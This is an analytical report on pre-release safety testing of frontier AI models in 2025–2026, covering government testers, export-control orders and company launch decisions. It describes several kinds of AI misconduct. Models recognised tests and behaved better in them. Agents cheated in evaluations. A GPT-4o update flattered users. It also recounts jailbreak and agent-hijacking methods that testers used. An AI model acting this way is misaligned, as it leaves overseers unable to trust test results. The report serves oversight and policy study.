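| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Unknown | Early access, then attacks on the released product | Two weaknesses that an attacker could combine | Added safeguard after launch |
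| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | About 28 days | Model, its written reasoning and background from OpenAI | Catastrophic risk unlikely in the areas tested | No change known |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Unknown, but too short | Pre-release model | Part of the work unfinished | Delay and restrictions, with no known link to UK AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | Unknown | Versions with and without refusals | A protected version refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse | No separate change known |
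| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | None | None | Release to vetted users |

Three or four weeks seems generous by industry standards, and METR's figures stand out mainly because it publishes them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, most of which have no public record. The table may therefore over-represent tests whose results companies were willing to disclose. It may also omit the most sensitive findings, which could be the ones that changed a release most.

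The clearest effects of this testing are repairs to flaws that testers found. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI had attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. CAISI combined conventional security flaws with a way of misleading the AI, though either kind of weakness alone might have looked harmless. The attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an outsider control the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

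UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it versions without some of the safeguards and let it see the reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous requests. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed its software in response to some and retrained its filters in response to others.

Anthropic published a similar account the same day. It had given both institutes several versions of the filters that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, along with internal documents and unprotected models. The testers found a jailbreak that worked on many different questions, as well as ways to disguise harmful requests. Anthropic patched the individual weaknesses, and one finding led it to redesign part of the filter system. Anthropic said the length of the collaboration helped, because testers who already knew how the filters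 worked could find subtler problems.

These cases are better evidence that outside testing had an effect than a delayed launch would be, because each links a specific finding to a specific fix. But the accounts come from the companies, which had reason to present the partnerships as a success. An internal team might also have found some of the same flaws a month later. For example, Anthropic might have retrained Claude Opus 4 even without Apollo's warning, because its own tests had found related problems in early versions.

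None of these repairs is known to have delayed a launch. That's partly good news, because a company that can fix a flaw in a day has little reason to hide it. A flaw that would take two months to fix is a harder case, and no published account describes one.

### The five questions

| Tester | Who sets the minimum | Who checks | Who can delay a release | Cost of a breach | Known effect on releases |
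|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Nobody; the company agrees to access | CAISI | The company | No legal penalty | Repairs to ChatGPT Agent and Claude's filters |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | The NSA sets the threshold; no minimum time is public | The NSA and other agencies | The company | None in the order | None public |
| UK AISI | Nobody; the company agrees to access | UK AISI | The company | No legal penalty | Repairs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards |
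| METR and other outside evaluators | Their agreement with the company | The evaluator, subject to redactions | The company | A critical report | Possibly the retraining of Claude Opus 4 |

Testing of this kind is better at revealing weak safeguards than at punishing companies that skip tests. In the condition for keeping a long test, it can raise q, the chance of detection, but only if the tester learns what the company left out. It does little to raise F, the penalty, unless the tester can publish its findings or another agency acts. The June stop on CAISI's reports therefore removed one of the few penalties CAISI had.

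A company can still gain from cooperating, because it gets free help from experienced government hackers and would much rather hear of a flaw from them than from a criminal. This incentive is strongest for flaws that are cheap to fix. A company has much less reason to invite testers who might conclude that the model should not be released at all.

### What a passed test shows

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, while testers who find none in a week may have missed one or lacked the access needed to find it.

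Some of the uncertainty comes from testers having too little time, while an attacker can keep trying for months after the release. If a jailbreak succeeds with probability r on each independent attempt, testers who make n attempts will miss it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. If it works once in 1,000 attempts on average, testers who make 100 attempts have less than a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, and they need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

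Hard tasks need long periods of work as well as many attempts. Astra took 41 hours to defeat the official release of a browser. A tester limited to one working day per target would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Testers also get better with practice at drawing out what a model can do, so their first week with a new model is probably the least productive.

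Extra testing time helps less if the model recognises that it is being tested. A test can differ from ordinary work in obvious ways, such as invented company names or a temptation placed too conveniently. Suppose a model would take a forbidden shortcut in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would then see the shortcut in only 2% of their trials. Running ten times as many trials would make the 2% estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 10%.

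There is some evidence that models sometimes recognise tests and behave better in them. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers weakened the internal signals associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour rose in some of the tests. METR, which could read GPT-5's written reasoning, found that this model also sometimes speculated about being tested. A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning, so the absence of such remarks is only weak reassurance.

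Models can also inflate test results. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, for example by finding the answer instead of solving the problem. An inflated result could lead a company to add unnecessary safeguards. Hiding an ability is more dangerous, because the company may then release the model without the safeguards it needs.

Testers may also have examined a different version of the model from the one customers receive. METR tested an earlier version of o3, and Apollo's warning applied to an early version of Opus 4. Companies keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch, and a change that makes it more helpful could also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would catch some of these changes, but it would take time just when the company most wants to launch.

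More realistic tests make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI tried this by simulating 54,000 coding tasks taken from its own staff's real work. Evaluators inside a company may be able to go further. If METR's staff can read records of what Claude did during an ordinary week at Anthropic, they can look for misbehaviour in work that the model had no reason to think was a test.

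## Releases that the US government restricted in June 2026

CAISI's testers cannot hold back a release, but other US officials restricted two releases within two weeks in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export-control law to force two Anthropic models off the market three days after their launch. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers, and OpenAI agreed.

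### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were one model in two forms, as were their 5.1 successors. Fable was open to the public and had more filters against help with cyberattacks. Mythos went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had similarly restricted its first Mythos model earlier in the year.

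Before the launch, testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. They included the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks help with a wide range of dangerous tasks.

Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, worded requests so that Fable identified flaws in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

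At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the group comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version with weaker safeguards came back first, probably because Anthropic knew who each Mythos customer was, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after nearly 19 days offline.

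### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers some transfers to foreigners inside the United States, as well as items such as machines and computer files that leave the country. For example, an engineer in Seattle who gives controlled source code to a Canadian colleague may have exported it to Canada.

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export a particular item. Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The regulation fits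 the order badly, because the order also shut out people with no link to those services, including ordinary users in Britain.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. When someone in Berlin sends Fable a question, the model's files stay on the provider's servers and only an answer goes to Berlin. Mayer Brown points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacks that power now.

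The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation, and with enough answers gain much of Fable's ability. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument hard to reconcile with the department's own rules. Those rules don't count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover its source code.

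Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the order.

Even if it is lawful, an export order is an awkward way to stop a dangerous release. It bars only foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that checked its customers' citizenship could keep selling to Americans, including criminals. The order's main advantage is speed. Anthropic shut down both models on the evening it received the letter, and the officials who sent it did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

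### The new filter and Anthropic's promises

Anthropic restored access to Fable by working with the government to train another filter. It recognises the kind of request in Amazon's report, blocks it and passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks that technique over 99% of the time. It also causes more harmless coding requests to be blocked than before.

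Fable's filters already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A weak jailbreak gets some of these requests past the filters but does not unlock dangerous help. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique a weak jailbreak. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one.

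CAISI tested the safeguards with and without the new filter. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI doesn't appear to have published the results. If Anthropic's account is right, CAISI's opinion is a reason to lift the ban and also to doubt that it was necessary.

Lutnick attached conditions to the models' return. According to a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic must look for security risks and address them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change.

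Anthropic also published four commitments of its own:

1. Give the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
2. Tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing.
3. Provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
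4. Work towards a shared, voluntary standard of security and testing for the whole industry.

Anthropic has more reason to keep these promises than the signers of September's White House accord have to keep theirs, because Lutnick can bring back the controls. But the first promise includes no minimum number of days and leaves open who decides whether a model is enough of an advance to qualify. Anthropic also doesn't promise to wait for the officials' conclusions.

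The dispute also showed that Anthropic and the government had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. OpenAI wrote in September that it too was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

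### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June, Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model to a small group of customers first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

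OpenAI began the restricted release on 26 June with about 20 companies. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might need to release the model in stages, but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

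OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to the arrangement becoming the "long-term default" because the arrangement kept the best tools from businesses and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI accepted it as the fastest route to a wide release. The company's own rules would have allowed it to release GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, immediately with its safeguards. OpenAI placed the model below the Critical threshold because it had found flaws in two browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not built a complete attack on its own.

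Testing continued during the restricted release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers. CAISI ran its own tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released all three versions to the general public on 9 July, through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its interface for developers. This was 13 days after the restricted release, close to the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for.

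A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this and said that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had let officials approve its customers one by one, and it announced the launch date only after CAISI's tests and further meetings with officials.

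### What caused each restriction

| Model | Release outcome | Role of testing | Role of legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Withdrawal for nearly 19 days, then an added safeguard | Amazon's findings preceded the order | Direct |
| Mythos 5 | Withdrawal for two weeks, then a restricted audience | None known | Direct |
| GPT-5.6 | Restricted audience, with a 13-day delay for everyone else | CAISI and others tested during the delay | No known threat, but a recent example |

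A government order took Fable off the market, but a test seems to have prompted the order. The testers who examined Fable before its release had not persuaded anyone to stop the release. Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable, so it can't fully explain why the order also covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave a broader reason at a House hearing in July. He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

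Officials may have tried persuasion first. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, OpenAI knew what could happen to a company that refused.

The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify. OpenAI had started working with the government before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot explain why it first shared the model. But it accepted the approved list of customers, which it had not expected and openly disliked, two weeks after the government had shut down its chief rival's best model. The agreement was probably a response to pressure, though formally voluntary. OpenAI also had its own reasons for a gradual launch. It wrote that benchmarks could not capture every way people might combine the model with other tools.

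Kessler made the threat explicit after both models were back on sale, when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in Trump's June order. For a developer deciding whether to join the review, this threat matters more than the order's lack of a penalty.

Such a penalty can be large. If Fable would have earned $5 million a day, 18 days without it would have cost Anthropic $90 million, less whatever customers spent on its older models instead. The full $90 million would be 90 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, noted that investors might question whether it could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling out its models.

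A large penalty makes companies test more only if careful companies are less likely to face it. Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable's safeguards before launch, and the government restricted the model anyway. Other companies therefore had reason to reach an agreement with officials before a launch, which may involve more testing or only more meetings.

### The government's reasons and its critics

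Officials feared that hostile users would bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking ability, which Anthropic described as greater than that of any other model and of all but the most skilled human experts. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

The evidence about Fable was much weaker. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the order had a factual basis (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). His view supports Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models. The government may still have had other evidence, since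 Kessler insisted that it makes independent assessments, but outsiders can't check this because the administration told CAISI that same month to stop publishing assessments of models.

Some critics suspected that the order to Anthropic was politically motivated. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order to Anthropic was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that the government acted purely out of a grudge. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch, and officials have not fully explained the difference.

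Representative Lori Trahan objected that the administration was choosing "company by company" who could use the newest model, with no law, process or oversight. Her objection holds even if the officials were right about the danger, because a business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no published criteria to meet. TNW (2026) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has also argued that the United States now regulates AI without clear rules, leaving companies to negotiate case by case.

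Anthropic agrees with Trahan more than it disagrees with the government's aims. It wants officials to have the power to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

### Whether the risk fell

The new filter makes one technique much less useful. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable can still find the flaws in Amazon's report, because the filter catches the request but doesn't remove the ability. A filter tuned to one technique also does nothing about techniques that nobody has found yet.

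Even if the filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects the answers the filter misses to lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring may catch someone who keeps trying. Weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, so closing this gap probably prevented little harm.

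The ban also had drawbacks for safety. Organisations that used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. With Fable unavailable, the accessible model with the highest score on one test of long tasks was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Tom's Hardware. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight Chinese model, so an American export order cannot restrict it.

OpenAI later reported, in its account of the path to Astra, that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI presents these figures as a measure of the model's own refusals, and separate filters could still have caught many of the other requests. The figures show that OpenAI could make a model much harder to misuse within two months of the July launch. The extra 13 days may have let testers find and repair some weaknesses, but neither OpenAI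 nor CAISI appears to have published a list of them.

Limits on customers also did nothing about dangers during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Later releases

No later release in 2026 is known to have been subject to an export order or a government-approved customer list like the one for GPT-5.6. Of these later releases, Astra had the most government involvement. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed it under the voluntary framework. He said "we of course did it" and called the process productive.

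However, the government does not seem to have ordered Astra's delay. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme and was due to reach paying customers within days. This looks like a faster version of the GPT-5.6 release, except that OpenAI presented the limits as its own. Later in September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and again said the decision was its own.

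Officials can also affect a release without changing its date. A company that expects a 30-day review can avoid a delay by handing over its model while its own tests are still running. It can also tighten a filter because it expects an objection. After June, Anthropic and OpenAI both had good reason to take such steps, so the absence of new orders could mean that the threat of one changed the companies' behavior, or that officials found nothing serious enough to act on.

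Access to Mythos shows the clearest sign of lasting influence. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations when it released the model, two months after the export controls had ended. On 9 November, Anthropic invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through vetting programmes it had recently expanded, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Officials may have become more relaxed about Mythos by then, or Anthropic may have become better at vetting its customers.

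## Releases that companies delayed, restricted or hurried on their own

Before June 2026, no American official is known to have asked a company to hold back a model. Companies decided for themselves when to release models and to whom, and they still make most of these decisions. The table lists nine of them.

| Model and date | Test result | Company's explanation | Commercial stake | Release outcome |
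|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | An early version answered dangerous questions | It needed months of safety work | Small, since no rival was close | Launch about seven months after training |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Within the company's limit for release | It did not cut corners | Google's conference began the next day | No delay, after a reported week of tests |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Within the company's limit for release | Automation had made tests faster | Several rivals had similar models | No delay known |
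| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores, but some testers had doubts | Users in a trial liked it | Hundreds of millions of users | Release, then withdrawal within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out a weapons threshold | Precaution | Extra computing and some blocked requests | Added safeguards |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Below "High" even after hostile retraining | Nobody can recall published files | Little direct revenue | Delay of about three weeks |
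| First Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Found and exploited old, unknown software flaws | Defenders should have it first | Lost sales and up to $100 million in credits | Restricted audience |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | No result known to have affected the date | None given for the timing | Astra was winning business customers | No delay known |
| A new Anthropic base model, 2026 | None, since training had not begun | Better protection against theft | Slower progress against rivals | Training delayed by over a month |

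### Seven months between training and launch

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It spent about six of those months on safety work, and more than 50 outside specialists tried to get dangerous answers from the model. When testers asked how to kill as many people as possible with one dollar, an early version listed ways to do it, but after the safety work, the released version refused. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer forbidden requests.

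OpenAI signed the White House commitments four months after it launched GPT-4 and published its first safety framework nine months after the launch, so no framework or pledge can explain why it waited to release the model. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting, because ChatGPT was already attracting users with an older model and no competitor was selling anything as good as GPT-4.

In late 2022, before GPT-4's release, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested an early version of the model on some Bing users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it.

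Anthropic had held back a model even earlier. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. In March 2023 it explained that it had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic may have made a large sacrifice by giving up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, but its reason for waiting disappeared once OpenAI launched one.

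### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Claude Opus 4 is the strongest candidate for a release that a safety framework changed. Before the launch on 22 May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons, and its policy at the time required it to treat such a model as if it had. Anthropic applied Level 3 only to Opus 4, as a precaution, and released the smaller Sonnet 4 under the ordinary Level 2, although Contrary Research writes that the Claude 4 family "required" the first Level 3 safety classification.

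The main addition was a set of filters that block harmful exchanges about weapons. In research Anthropic published that February, a prototype cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it used 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic might have added filters without a threshold, since it had already invested in them. But the policy barred it from releasing Opus 4 without working filters, so the threshold gave its engineers a deadline.

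Anthropic also had to protect the model against theft, but eight days before the launch it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, but a requirement does not constrain a company much if the company can amend it the week before it applies.

### Three extra weeks for open weights

OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. On 10 June 2025 Altman moved it to later in the summer because researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the model's files back once they were public. The model came out on 5 August.

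OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to learn what a criminal could do with the model's files. It rewarded one copy for solving biological problems with the help of a web browser and another for solving hacking exercises. Neither copy reached the High threshold, and both did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI was already selling with safeguards in place. OpenAI had outside experts review the method.

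The framework probably contributed to this delay, because a High rating would have required safeguards that any user of an open-weight model can remove. OpenAI also had little to lose by waiting, since it was giving the model away. Safety may not have been the only reason. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the same day as Altman's second announcement, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to use the time to improve its own model.

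### The first Mythos model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says this announcement pushed the Trump administration into its new role as the industry's gatekeeper. The administration took on that role after Anthropic had restricted the model, so officials cannot have caused the restriction.

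Anthropic offered Mythos only to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, as R&D World reported. Fable 5 became available to the public nine weeks after this limited release.

Anthropic's framework probably didn't require any of this, since it has no threshold for cyberattacks. Fear of the consequences is enough to explain the decision. If criminals had used Mythos to attack a hospital or a bank in its first week on sale, Anthropic would have lost customers, faced lawsuits and invited harsh regulation, so even a purely selfish developer might have held the model back.

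Restricting Mythos had other advantages for Anthropic. It advertised to potential customers that the company had a model too powerful to sell, and R&D World expected Anthropic to charge a premium for it later. Within three days, Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) linked the restriction to the company's planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market. Serving a small group of users also takes less computing power, which mattered because Anthropic had underestimated how much it would need, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). These advantages don't make the danger less real, but they do make the Mythos case weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint hurt its business.

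OpenAI had used a similar approach in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse and published larger and larger versions as it found no strong evidence of harm. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. By 2026 the danger was far easier to demonstrate, because the owner of a piece of software can check whether a security flaw exists.

### One week for GPT-4o

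OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference began. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic dangers into a single week, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper.

OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team also said that they hadn't skipped any tests but had decided afterwards never to work that way again. A team can run every planned test in a week if people work long enough hours, but they then have little time to investigate an odd result, such as, in Astra's case, the Chrome benchmark score that OpenAI later doubted.

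The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had released GPT-4o after safety tests based on incomplete data. According to the newspaper's sources, an analysis after the release found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card, published in August, rated the model "medium" for persuasion, just above the boundary with "low". OpenAI's framework allowed it to release a medium model, so a longer test might not have changed the launch. The danger of testing this way is that a company may learn that a model exceeds its limit only after the public has it.

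OpenAI had both a framework and a White House pledge by then, but neither set a minimum length for the tests.

### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, after allowing several months in the past. The paper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which came out on 16 April, though METR had about three weeks with an earlier version of the model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

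OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation makes many tests faster. A computer can put 322 virology questions to a model in minutes. The 200,000 processor-hours of searching for jailbreaks in Astra would take 10,000 processors only 20 hours. Human testers in 2022 would have needed months to make as many attempts.

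Other tests depend on a person or on a long chain of steps. More processors would not have shortened Astra's 41-hour attack on a browser, because each step depended on the last. A human uplift trial takes as long as its volunteers need, which may explain why companies so rarely run one. Automation could therefore make testing faster but less thorough, if a company kept the tests it could automate and dropped the slow ones.

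OpenAI had said it would retrain versions of its models for dangerous tasks to see how capable someone could make them. The Financial Times reported that it had done so only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that the public deserved to know if the company was not doing what it had said it would. Four months after the article, OpenAI published this kind of test for gpt-oss. It may have taken the criticism seriously, or it may have had more reason to run the test on a model whose files anyone could retrain.

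There is no comparable insider account of test length for 2026, and the companies' documents rarely give start and end dates for testing. The known dates suggest that OpenAI's leading models got more time than o3 did. The government first saw GPT-5.6 about six weeks before the public launch, and OpenAI launched Astra almost four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. But these were the most closely watched launches of the year, and smaller upgrades may have received much less time.

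### An update that users rejected

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. It could also encourage anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the mistake in unusual detail on 2 May. The update had scored well on automated tests, and a small group of users had preferred it in a trial. Some expert testers had thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and chose to rely on the test and trial results, which it described as "the wrong call". It has since said that it would block a launch over such problems even if it had no measurement of them, and that it would let volunteers try some updates before release.

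OpenAI's account of this launch suggests that running the same tests for longer would have produced the same good scores, although the launch often appears in lists of rushed releases. The people who noticed the problem lacked the authority to stop the launch. The framework did not help because flattery was not among the dangers it tracked.

Users, rather than any formal check, caused the withdrawal. They could see the problem within hours, complain in public and move to another chatbot. They would have had no way to tell that a model had become better at helping someone make a weapon, and most would never have asked it for such help.

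### A launch to answer Astra

Anthropic faced pressure to speed up soon after 12 September 2026, when its chief executive, Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to go more slowly. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cited three people who said the company was considering launching a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days after that. The report did not name the model, but it was very probably this one.

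Anthropic was under clear commercial pressure. Astra had taken about 13% of the business spending on AI that the expense company Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the previous week, for the first time in over two and a half years. Some investors were reconsidering Anthropic's position before its IPO, but others doubted that Astra was a serious threat, because large companies are slow to replace suppliers. Anthropic's annualised revenue, over $65 billion in July, was still well above OpenAI's $40 billion.

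One of the sources also said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of its decision, and nobody has reported that it shortened a test. Anthropic declined to comment. The episode is evidence that a rival's success can influence when a safety-minded company wants to launch. It would be evidence of haste only if Anthropic had planned a later date, and outsiders don't know whether it had.

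OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, when it was under less pressure from investors. Altman had already confirmed on 12 September that the company would not go public in 2026, because concern about AI safety made it a bad time. A company with a popular new model on sale also loses less by holding back the next one.

### What employees have said

Employees know about decisions that companies don't report in system cards. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He made the accusation under his own name and had first-hand knowledge, although he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

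Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and later left, described a similar pressure. According to The State of AI, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

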